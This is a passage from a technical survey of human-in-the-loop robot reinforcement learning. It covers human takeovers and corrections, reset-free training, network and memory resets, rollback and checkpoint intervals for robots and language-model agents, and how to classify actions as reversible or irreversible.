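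The operator watches for signs that the robot is heading for a state it can't recover from, or is stuck in a habit that it would take a long time to leave by itself. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people actually step in. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL's method. The study recorded 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled roughly 40,000.

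To judge these steps, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. The difference lay in the steps before it, where the estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen. In their model, a person is likely to step in when

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

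where V* is the value of a state under the reference policy, k is the number of steps the person looks back, and δ is the least progress they will tolerate.

On new data, this rule caught 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based only on the latest action. But people stepped in at fewer than one in five of the moments it flagged, so stalled progress only partly explains why they intervene. It still matters for credit assignment, because a person who steps in after a long stall isn't objecting to the last move in particular.

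An operator takes over a single robot arm with a 3D mouse, but one mouse isn't enough for two arms. For two arms, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a second pair that copied the robot's movements while it worked on its own, so the operator could take hold of the second pair in the right position and continue without making the robot jump. For single arms, they removed rotation from the controls to make steering easier, but this also prevented corrections that required twisting the gripper.

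To correct the robot, the operator moves it out of trouble, and can do so several times in one attempt. Luo and colleagues warn against habitually taking over for long stretches that end in success. The learner then overestimates its values, especially early on, and training can become unstable. This is probably because the neural network extends the high values of the operator's moves to similar moves by the policy, even though the policy's moves would not have led to success.

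**Handing back.** When the operator hands back control, the policy continues from wherever the robot is. If this happens before the task is finished, the robot can try to complete it, and the result is evidence of how well its own policy works. A policy with a memory also needs a signal that somebody else was steering, as Conrad's drones showed. Similarly, a language-model agent should reread a file after a person has edited it, or it may overwrite the correction with its earlier version.

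**Storing.** HIL-SERL keeps corrections in both of its buffers, so each one is more likely to enter a batch than one of the policy's own steps, by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{N_{\text{policy}}}{N_{\text{human}}}$$

where N_policy is the size of the buffer that holds all steps taken during training, and N_human is the size of the buffer that holds demonstrations and corrections. With 20,000 steps in the first and 1,500 in the second, each correction counts about 14 times as much. The factor grows as the robot practises on its own, so an early correction, good or bad, keeps its influence for a long time.

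### What HIL-SERL achieved

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with a policy that learned by imitation from the same amount of human data.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
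| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Over 12 tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, while HIL-SERL succeeded every time. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. A robot that only copies people tends to work at their pace, while one that learns from a discounted reward gets more reward by finishing sooner.

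These figures show the benefit of learning from reward as well as from people. They don't isolate the benefit of takeover, because both systems learned from human data and the Jenga robot reached 100% without any live corrections. Luo and colleagues still consider corrections crucial for the harder tasks. Their previous system, which used demonstrations but no corrections, handled simpler and shorter tasks.

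Operators intervene less often as training goes on, partly because they deliberately hold back as the success rate rises. A fall in interventions is therefore a poor measure of progress. A better measure is the number of successes in attempts where nobody is allowed to help.

### Who decides when to take over

In HIL-SERL and the older HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over from the robot. In HG-DAgger, the person takes over whenever the robot does badly, and the robot then learns to copy what they did. Both methods need someone to watch the robot all the time.

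The robot can ask for help instead. With ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021), the robot requests a takeover when its situation is unlike those in its training data or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The designer sets a limit on how often it may ask. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%, and it demanded less of the supervisors.

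Robot-requested takeover depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own chance of success. If the robot wrongly estimates that chance as high, it won't request help, and a person doing something else won't notice the problem. This method therefore suits tasks where an undetected failure does little harm, such as dropping a part back into a bin.

A learned intervention model such as UniIntervene determines when to intervene, in place of the person or the robot's own policy. It intervenes when progress stalls, which is also when the people in the Q-OIL study tended to step in.

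### How good are the corrections?

Copying a correction makes sense only if the correction is better than what the robot would have done. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this by comparing the reference value of each human action with that of the action the robot had proposed. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

Other measures gave similar results. After a typical corrective action, the robot would need 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action. The figure was 1.91 for demonstrations, which people give without hurry from the start of a task. About 30% of takeovers left the robot farther from its goal than before, and 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have.

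These numbers may be somewhat too harsh. The reference values are themselves learned, so they can be too low for a sound approach that the reference policy seldom tried, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often used a different approach from the one the robot eventually settled on. The simplified controls and on-screen view may also have made steering harder for the participants. But they were experienced operators, and beginners would probably do worse.

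A clumsy correction can still be useful. A person who drags the peg off the rim by a roundabout route shows the robot a part of the task that it might not have reached by itself for a long time. The learner should then treat the correction as something to explore, and use the reward to judge whether it was good.

### Four ways to learn from a takeover

HG-DAgger copies the person's actions, including their mistakes. HIL-SERL stores the actions as experience and evaluates them by the reward they lead to, which is safer but can take longer.

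RLIF, the system behind the peg-inserting arm, learns from the fact that a person stepped in, regardless of how well they steer. Its only reward is the penalty for the step before a takeover, so the policy with the highest total reward is the one people interrupt least. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, value learning also passes the penalty back to earlier steps. An action is worth −0.9 if it leads to a takeover one step later, and −0.81 if the takeover comes two steps later. That partly solves the problem of the long stall, because the steps that led into it lose value too.

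RLIF works even if the operator controls the robot badly, provided they step in at the right times. But it treats the absence of a takeover as approval, so if the operator looks away for ten minutes, the robot is trained as though everything it did in that time was fine.

Q-OIL, the learning method Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, does nearly the opposite by adding a bonus to the actions the person takes. The danger is that the robot learns to get into trouble to collect the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the peg is stuck on the rim. The person's first corrective move earns 0.5, and ordinary value learning then assigns a credit of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the move that got the peg stuck.

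Q-OIL prevents this by learning two sets of values. One, Q_task, uses only the task reward. The other, Q_opt, adds the bonus but looks ahead with the first set:

$$\text{target for } Q_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here b is the bonus if a person took the action and 0 otherwise. The policy follows Q_opt, so it favors the person's moves. The values used for looking ahead contain no bonus, so the move that got the peg stuck earns nothing extra. In simulation, a version with a single set of values got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The policy also copies the person's actions, but only weakly.

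| Method | What the learner does with a takeover | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions | The corrections are close to the best possible |
| HIL-SERL | Stores the actions and judges them by reward | Success is easy to detect, and there is time to practise |
| RLIF | Penalizes the step before the takeover | The person watches closely and steps in at the right times |
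| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus to the person's actions and copies them weakly | The corrections help on average, and success is easy to detect |

Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train a simulated arm with each of six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger learned something, but the corrections it copied limited its performance. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn. The runs lasted only 8,000 and 12,000 steps. At ten commands a second, 8,000 steps take about 13 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed at least an hour on the tasks in its own paper. The result favours Q-OIL when time is short but doesn't show which method is best after a full training run.

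In three single-arm tasks on real robots, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort, but one operator supervised all three tasks. Two more tasks used a pair of arms and compared Q-OIL with a reinforcement learning method that also copies corrections but has no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, and the other method never did. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

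The bonus is meant to fade as people intervene less, because fewer of the stored steps then include it. But in the backpack task the operator still accounted for 18% of all training steps, so the bonus had not faded much by the end. A designer can lower the bonus on a fixed schedule to make sure it disappears.

Simple copying is hard to beat when the corrections are perfect. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the person with a program that always succeeded, imitation methods such as HG-DAgger did about as well as the other methods. Many published comparisons use simulated people, and the choice of simulation can change which method does best. HG-DAgger looked better with a simulated person who stepped in after each poor action, while HIL-SERL looked better with one who stepped in at random. Before choosing a learning rule, it is worth recording a few hours of takeovers by the people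 who will do the job and checking how often their corrections help.

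## Resetting the environment and resetting the agent's memory

Corrections help only while the task is still possible. If the peg has rolled off the bench, the environment needs to be reset. If the peg is in place but the arm keeps repeating an old mistake, the person may want to reset the agent's memory instead.

### Why training starts over after each attempt

Standard reinforcement learning runs in separate attempts, each beginning from one of a small set of starting states. Resetting gives the agent repeated practice at the task and gets it out of situations where it can't earn any reward. In a simulation, resetting takes almost no time or effort. On a robot, a person who takes 15 seconds to put the objects back after each of 1,000 attempts spends over four hours on resets, and the robot collects no data during that time.

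Simply leaving out the resets can fail even when the agent can't break or lose anything. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated agent to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, the agent caught the ball and kept it there, because that earned the maximum reward. It got little practice at catching as a result and failed when the researchers started it with the ball hanging below the cup.

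### A second policy that undoes the first

Eysenbach and colleagues solved this by alternating between two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy learns from a separate reward to return the environment to its starting state.

The reset policy's value estimates also serve as a safety check. Before the forward policy takes action a in state s, the system blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy if

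$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min}$$

This is an *early abort*. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is roughly the probability of getting back. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent goes ahead if it estimates a 70% chance of return and aborts if it estimates 20%. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the forward policy can explore farther. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent requests a manual reset.

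In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated task where an arm could push a puck out of reach, an agent allowed one try per reset (N = 1) needed 64% fewer manual resets than with standard training. With four tries (N = 4), it needed about 86% fewer, but its reward fell by up to a quarter because it learns nothing while it keeps trying to rescue a lost puck.

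Early aborts depend on accurate value estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 value networks and aborted if any gave a value below the threshold. Even so, the agent can't learn to avoid a dead end until it has been in that one or a similar one. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a glass or nudged a block out of reach.

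### How agents do with few resets

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of simulated tasks for testing such methods. The researchers first trained an ordinary learner with resets from every 1,000 to every 200,000 steps, and performance fell as resets became rarer. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the drop was mostly numerical, because each value estimate depended on a longer chain of later estimates. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem. The same change didn't help a simulated fish learning to swim to a target, because the fish had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again.

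The main benchmark reset the scene only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The VaPRL method chooses useful starting points for the agent to practise from.

| Task | Ordinary learner, few resets | Forward and reset policies | VaPRL | Ordinary learner, frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug to a target | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Closing a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
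| Inserting a peg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents without resets drift away from the states that matter. In the peg task, for example, the peg got stuck around the box with the hole. Eysenbach and colleagues had solved a peg task with few resets, but their peg started in the hole, and the agent learned to insert it from gradually farther away. In the benchmark, the peg starts on the table, which is harder.

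Frequent resets also have a drawback, because an agent that always practises from a tidy start may come to depend on one. When Sharma and colleagues tested the mug agents from random starting positions, the one trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while the one trained with VaPRL lost 2%.

### Asking for a reset only when stuck

If a person resets the environment on a fixed schedule, some resets are unnecessary, and a stuck robot has to wait for the next one. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to request a reset when it reaches an *irreversible* state, meaning one it cannot get back from through its own actions. A classifier estimates whether the current state is reversible, and the agent requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5.

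The classifier learns from labels that the person supplies at each reset. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the first. They check the middle of the recording, then repeat the process on the later half if that state was still reversible, or on the earlier half if it wasn't. A recording of 25,000 steps takes about 15 checks.

The agent also learns to avoid dead ends. Any action that leads into one gets the value

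$$\frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which is what the agent would get by earning slightly less than the worst possible reward, R_min, forever. Here ε is a small penalty and has nothing to do with exploration. If R_min is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the value is −1.

In simulation, the agent needed 80 manual resets and about 1,000 labels to learn the mug task, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels to learn the peg task. Training took around 3 million steps, which would be about 83 hours at ten steps a second. At that rate, the peg task would need a reset about every 40 minutes. A simulated cheetah that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

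Like a robot that requests a takeover, an agent that wrongly estimates it doesn't need help won't call anyone. This can happen when a new kind of dead end first appears late in training. A simple safeguard would be to notify the person whenever the agent has gone unusually long without a success.

### Reset-free training in 2026

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on demonstrations that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Further training still requires resets. In *CRONOS* (2026), Wu, Fang and colleagues trained two such models further in simulation to move objects around a table. One model reached 65% success when the scene was reset after every attempt, 37% when it was reset after every fourth attempt, and 0% when it was reset after every 32nd. The other model's success rate fell in much the same way.

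Some of the loss can be recovered without a person's help. Returning only the arm to its usual starting pose raised the second model's success by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every fourth attempt and by 10 when it was reset every 32nd. Also resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach produced a larger gain, raising success from 14% to 64%. This rule still performed best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets. Training the model to put objects back itself worked no better than resetting on a fixed schedule. Wu and colleagues point out that this extra task is as hard to learn as the original one, and that the robot can push objects out of reach while practising it.

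Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoided most resets by choosing the next task to suit the scene. If a cube is in a bowl, for example, the robot practises taking it out. A vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible, and the system favours those with low recent success. On a real arm, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to repair the scene 30 times. If each repair or reset took 15 seconds, the repairs would have taken less than eight minutes, while resetting after every attempt would have taken almost two hours. The method relies on pairs of tasks that undo each other, so it wouldn't suit gluing or cutting.

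An object was out of reach in only two of those 30 repairs. In 21, the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, and in seven, the objects were hard to separate. The rule that worked well for Wu and colleagues would have missed the other 28 repairs. It also takes object positions directly from the simulator, while a real robot must estimate them from camera images.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, a system that uses a single demonstration to automate the help a person gives during an attempt. When the gripper strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, the system can move it back to a nearby point, but never to a part of the path it has already passed. If the arm stops making progress near the target object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.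 The system turns this help off once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

AutoSERL succeeded in 50 of 50 test attempts on all six tasks. The table compares its training time with that of HIL-SERL, which relies on human takeovers.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Inserting a plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
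| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Opening a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

AutoSERL still needs resets. Training runs in attempts of at most 300 steps, people label the successes, and these comparisons used fixed starting positions. The robot works with an object already in its hand, so moving the arm back probably resets most of the scene, but somebody would have to pick up the plug if the robot dropped it.

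A robot can also ask for help too readily. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had an arm move a cube into a tray and back out. One rule had it call a person only when the cube was out of reach, and the other had it also call after two failures in a row. The second rule doubled the number of interventions per success, from 0.14 to 0.29, and saved no robot time. Placing attempts succeeded around 60% of the time, and about as often right after a failure. At that rate, two consecutive attempts both fail 16% of the time by chance. The study covers only five sessions, and much of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked away. Still, a run of failures is a good reason for a reset only if it is longer than chance would explain.

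### What a full memory reset deletes

A full memory reset, such as the Co-Explorer's, deletes the policy, the stored experience and any record of where the agent has been. The person should make the scene safe first, because the agent starts again untrained. Without visit counts, every setting is treated as new, so a novelty bonus leads the agent to revisit settings it has already explored. A robot that had learned to reset its own scene or recognize dead ends also loses those abilities, so the person has to reset the environment more often for a while.

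Getting rid of a bad habit seldom requires deleting all this. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can overfit to their earliest experience. In an extreme test, they updated an agent's networks 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience. Nearly a million further steps of normal training didn't repair the damage.

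They also gave a failing agent's stored experience to an untrained copy of the agent. The copy learned quickly, so the data was good enough and the fault lay in the old network. Their remedy is to reinitialize some or all of the network at intervals while keeping the stored experience, called the replay buffer. On one set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average score for the middle half of the results from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

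Performance dips after each network reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. A robot taking ten commands a second would therefore move clumsily for at least several minutes. *AltNet* (2025) attributes such drops to letting the untrained network act. A designer can avoid much of the risk by training the new network on the replay buffer before it controls the robot.

In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), resets revived large, fully connected networks that had stopped improving, but did nothing for networks with many connections removed. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks lose most of their ability to learn very early in training, and lose less after each later reset. Nikishin and colleagues reset their control agents every 200,000 steps, which is more than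 five hours at ten steps a second. An arm that learns its task in 41 minutes would finish long before the first reset, so it needs one only if something goes wrong.

### Resetting or giving more feedback

All these agents learned from a programmed reward, so the experiments don't show when a person should wipe an agent instead of correcting it. A small calculation gives a rough guide. Suppose a network learns to predict feedback by minimizing the squared error, as the Co-Explorer's does. For any one move, its best prediction is then the average of the stored labels. After w outdated likes and k new dislikes, that is

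$$\frac{w-k}{w+k}$$

With 40 outdated likes, the person has to give 41 dislikes before the prediction turns negative. A full reset removes the 40 likes at once, but the person has to repeat all the feedback that was still right. Correction therefore takes less feedback than a reset until most of the old feedback is outdated. This threshold is only approximate, because real networks also apply each label to similar situations.

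A full reset also makes sense when nobody can tell good feedback from bad, for example after an hour of visitors pressing buttons at random. It won't help if the person training the agent keeps changing their mind, because the reset agent will receive the same contradictory feedback.

### Partial resets

If somebody presses the wrong button for ten minutes, deleting those labels from the buffer doesn't undo the training the network has already done on them. The system also has to train a new network on the remaining labels or return to a checkpoint from before the mistake. The buffer experiment by Nikishin and colleagues suggests that retraining could work, but they didn't test deleting selected feedback.

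Erasing one skill is straightforward if that skill has its own network. Telrandhe and Sharma used separate policies for placing and retrieving the cube, because a single policy trained on both had mixed them up. They could then retrain retrieval with 25 extra demonstrations without changing the placing policy. When one network handles every skill, the same weights usually affect several skills. The designer can delete one skill's data and train a new network on the rest, but then has to retest all the remaining skills.

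The best-tested partial resets act on units inside the network. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, move each unit's incoming weights part of the way toward fresh random values:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-r)\,w_{\text{old}} + r\,w_{\text{fresh}}$$

The fraction r is larger for units that contribute little to learning. A simulated walking robot trained this way for 400 million steps on ground that kept changing between slippery and rough, and its performance never collapsed in 15 runs. Under a strict definition of collapse, performance collapsed in more than 40% of runs with the methods that reset whole units. Partial resets of this kind help an agent keep learning, but they don't let a person choose what it forgets.

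### Finding out whether the world or the agent is at fault

A robot arm that misses a socket looks much the same whether the socket has moved or the arm's policy has gone wrong. The following tests distinguish these causes, starting with the easiest to run.

1. Pause learning and turn off exploratory actions, so that the policy stays the same throughout the test.

2. Return the arm and every object to their starting positions and run about ten attempts. If success returns to normal, the problem was the state of the world. The placing policy that Telrandhe and Sharma trained worked when run alone but failed five times out of five in continuous practice, until they had the arm return to its home position between attempts. For a policy that normally succeeds 60% of the time, five straight failures have only a 1% chance of being bad luck. Past logs can show the same thing: in the experiments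 by Wu and colleagues, success peaked after each scene reset and then declined. The person can reset the scene more often, or train the agent from messier starting positions so that it depends less on a tidy one.

3. If the agent still fails, have a person do the task by remote control with the same objects. If they can't do it either, look for a bent pin or a worn gripper. Check the camera images too, because someone looking straight at the bench won't notice that a camera has moved.

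4. If the person succeeds, compare a sample of the stored rewards or feedback with recordings of what happened. Correct or delete wrong labels and train a new network on the rest. A memory reset that keeps the wrong labels would only teach them again.

5. If the labels are right, train a new network on a copy of the buffer and test it from a clean start. If it does better than the old one, replace the network and keep the buffer. If it does equally badly, the stored experience probably lacks something the task requires, and the person should add demonstrations or corrections.

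## Rolling back the world, the learner or both

A reset discards good work along with the fault, while a rollback keeps everything from before the chosen checkpoint. The person therefore has to decide how far back to go and which parts of the system to roll back.

### What each kind of rollback leaves behind

Suppose the peg-inserting arm trains well for 30 minutes. Then somebody bumps the camera, and for five minutes the success detector rewards the arm for pressing the peg against the rim. The arm learns to do this and pushes the block with the hole out of place. The person notices, straightens the camera and looks at the saved checkpoints.

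| What goes back | What stays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Everything the arm has learned, good and bad | The arm pushes the block away again |
| The policy | The displaced block and all stored experience | The arm can't reach the hole, and it may relearn the fault from its replay buffer |
| The world, the policy and the buffer | Nothing from the last five minutes | The arm also loses what was useful, and may repeat the mistake if its cause remains |
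| All three, with a note of what went wrong | The lesson | The note may be wrong, or no longer true after the rollback |

Restoring only the world makes sense when the agent has learned something true from its mistake. If the arm had knocked the block over and received no reward, the person could put the block back and let the arm keep that experience. In this case, though, putting back only the block would leave the arm with its bad habit.

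Restoring only the policy is risky because the buffer still holds about 3,000 steps from the bad five minutes, and the learner keeps training on them. Nikishin and colleagues found that reset networks relearned quickly from the old buffer, which they compare to a model of the world that survives the reset. A fault stored in the buffer could come back just as quickly.

For this arm, the best choice is probably to restore the block and the policy, keep the buffer, and correct the wrong rewards. Five minutes contain at most 60 attempts of five seconds each, so a person can check them all.

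### Keeping the lesson

When a language-model agent's weights are fixed, rolling back the learner means rolling back its context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always do this by deleting the later text, but it can restore the world only as far as the agent's actions allow.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one part of a rollback is missing. Their system saves the agent's context and working files at every decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a short summary of the failed attempt. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the summary to the context. The researchers ran it on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4.

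| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context go back, summary kept | 87.8% |
| Only the files go back, summary kept | 65.9% |
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Files and context go back, no summary | 51.2% |
| Only the context goes back, summary kept | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. When only the context is rolled back, it describes files that have since changed, so the agent plans its next steps from incorrect information. Without the summary, nothing stops the agent from repeating its mistake. Repeating a mistake could also end the run, because a run stopped after five consecutive submissions failed the same requirement.

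The gap between 65.9% and 62.2% is only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The other gaps are much larger. Models newer than GPT-5.4 probably get stuck less often, which would shrink the benefit of rollback, but a mismatch between context and files would mislead them too.

One case shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair an astronomy library and build a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there recreated similar but not identical files and met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting from the beginning restored the files but erased the repairs, and none of 26 restarts produced a complete solution. AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, recorded the bad setting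 and met all ten requirements.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule by having the agent return to the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is gone. The agent would still be stuck at any later checkpoint, and it would lose finished work by going back further.

They also limit what the agent keeps from the abandoned attempt. It keeps facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the last failure, but no description of its current situation. For example, if the agent found a key in a drawer and picked it up, the rollback puts the key back, so it is still true that the drawer contains a key but no longer true that the agent is holding it. Facts that depended on an undone action need to be checked again.

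Using the model DeepSeek-V3, this agent succeeded 76.75% of the time on simulated science experiments. It succeeded 70.48% of the time when it kept the lessons but never rolled back, 69.37% when it rolled back without keeping the lessons, and 67.89% when it did neither. Rolling back and keeping the lessons together added almost nine percentage points, more than twice the sum of what each added alone.

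Rolling back more often isn't better. An older method made about three rollbacks per task, compared with about one for Yu and colleagues' method, and succeeded only 53.51% of the time. The methods also differ in other ways, but a rollback that interrupts a sound attempt wastes work. Yu and colleagues therefore let the agent only request a rollback, and a separate call to the same model decides whether to carry it out.

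### What a learner checkpoint contains

For an agent that changes its weights, a copy of the policy is only part of a checkpoint.

| Part | What happens if the checkpoint leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Weights of the policy and value networks | The agent has no earlier skill to return to |
| Optimiser state, such as running averages that set the size of each update | The first updates after the rollback may be too large or too small |
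| Replay buffer | The learner trains on later experience, or has none |
| Visit counts | A novelty bonus sends the agent to the wrong places |
| State of the random number generator | Nobody can repeat the run exactly |
| Normalisation statistics, which scale the network's inputs | The restored network receives inputs on a scale it never trained with |

Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, estimates that a checkpoint for resuming training is often two to three times the size of the model alone, mainly because it also stores the optimiser's state. The estimate excludes the replay buffer, which can be far larger when it holds camera images. If the buffer only grows, however, it doesn't have to be copied again at each save. The checkpoint can record how many steps the buffer held, and a rollback can delete any steps added later.

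Software defaults may not save all this. According to the *Callbacks* documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, the standard checkpoint function leaves out the replay buffer and the normalisation statistics unless the user asks for them. A designer who accepts the defaults and reloads a checkpoint after a crash gets the old policy with an empty buffer.

If a rollback also restores the agent's random number generator, the agent can draw the same exploratory moves again and run into the same trouble. This repetition is useful for finding a bug, but when the person wants the agent to try something else, the program should draw a new seed after the rollback.

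A system like HIL-SERL, which acts and learns in separate processes, has to roll back both processes at once. Otherwise the robot arm may keep acting on the newer policy and send data from those steps to the restored learner.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom loses more work when something goes wrong. Let C be the time that one save takes away from training, M the mean time between failures, and T the time between saves. Saving uses up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it costs T/2, and this happens once every M seconds. The share of time lost is therefore about

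$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}$$

Young derived this formula in 1974 for long computing jobs, in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*. If a save takes ten seconds and failures come every 5,000 seconds on average, the best interval is √100,000, or about 316 seconds. Saving and repeating lost work then each take about 3.2% of the time.

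The interval only needs to be roughly right. Halving or doubling it raises the total loss from 6.3% to just 7.9%, but saving every minute would lose 17% of the time, and saving every half hour would lose 19%.

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out that only the time the work is paused counts as saving time. If the program copies its data in the background and the arm pauses for one second, the best interval falls to 100 seconds. The restart time matters much less. Daly's refinement of the formula, summarized in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), adds the restart time to M, but a ten-minute restart lengthens the interval in the example only from 316 to 335 seconds. Both versions are approximations that work when the interval is much shorter than the time between failures.

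For a learning agent, "failure" should include anything that would make a person roll back, such as a crash or a period of wrong feedback. Young's formula assumes that failures come at random, but many of these don't, so a designer should also save a checkpoint before a known risk, such as changing the reward or handing the training to a new operator.

### Errors found late

Young's formula also assumes that someone notices a failure immediately, so the newest checkpoint is always sound. But a learner can have a bad habit for a long time before anyone notices, and by then the newest checkpoint contains it.

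*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) gives a simple case from computer hardware. An error occurs just before the second checkpoint, and the system detects it just after. The second checkpoint is already corrupt, so the system has to return to the first. If detection never takes longer than one interval, two checkpoints are enough. In general, if people notice a fault within time L, the number to keep is

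$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{T} \right\rceil + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a save every 316 seconds and faults that go unnoticed for up to half an hour, that makes seven checkpoints.

Often nobody knows the longest possible delay between an error and its detection. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, warn that keeping any fixed number of checkpoints can then lead to an unrecoverable failure. One precaution that takes little storage is to thin out old checkpoints instead of deleting them all, for example by keeping one from each hour and one from each day.

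It also helps to test the learner before deleting old checkpoints. Benoit, Herault and colleagues propose erasing the oldest checkpoint only after a successful check, and returning to it if the check fails. For a robot, the check could be a set of attempts without exploration or human help. Ten attempts may not reveal a small decline, though. A policy whose success rate has fallen from 95% to 80% still has about a one in nine chance of succeeding on all ten.

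### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

A checkpoint of the learner is data, so a program can always load it, but the world is harder to restore. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's actions into three classes.

| Class | Meaning | On a computer | On a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action removes the effect completely | Ticking a box in a form nobody has submitted | Moving the empty gripper to one side |
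| Compensatable | The effect remains, but another action can counteract it | Sending a mistaken notice, then a cancellation | Spilling screws that somebody can pick up |
| Irreversible | No action restores the earlier state | Deleting an archive, or completing a financial settlement | Cutting or gluing a part |

Compensating steps come from databases. *POLAR* (2026) traces their use in agents to the Saga pattern of Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), which pairs each step of a long job with a compensating step that counteracts it. If the job fails halfway, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The resulting state is acceptable but not identical to the original. For example, people will still have read a mistaken notice even after the system corrects it.

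Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a company may restore a web page from a perfect copy made before a leak, but people who read the leaked version will still know what it said.

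They also rated 536 tools that agents can call, on a finer, five-level scale. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 57% as irreversible. These are draft ratings, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 stayed the same. Almost all the changes were to ratings that meant the action was harder to undo.

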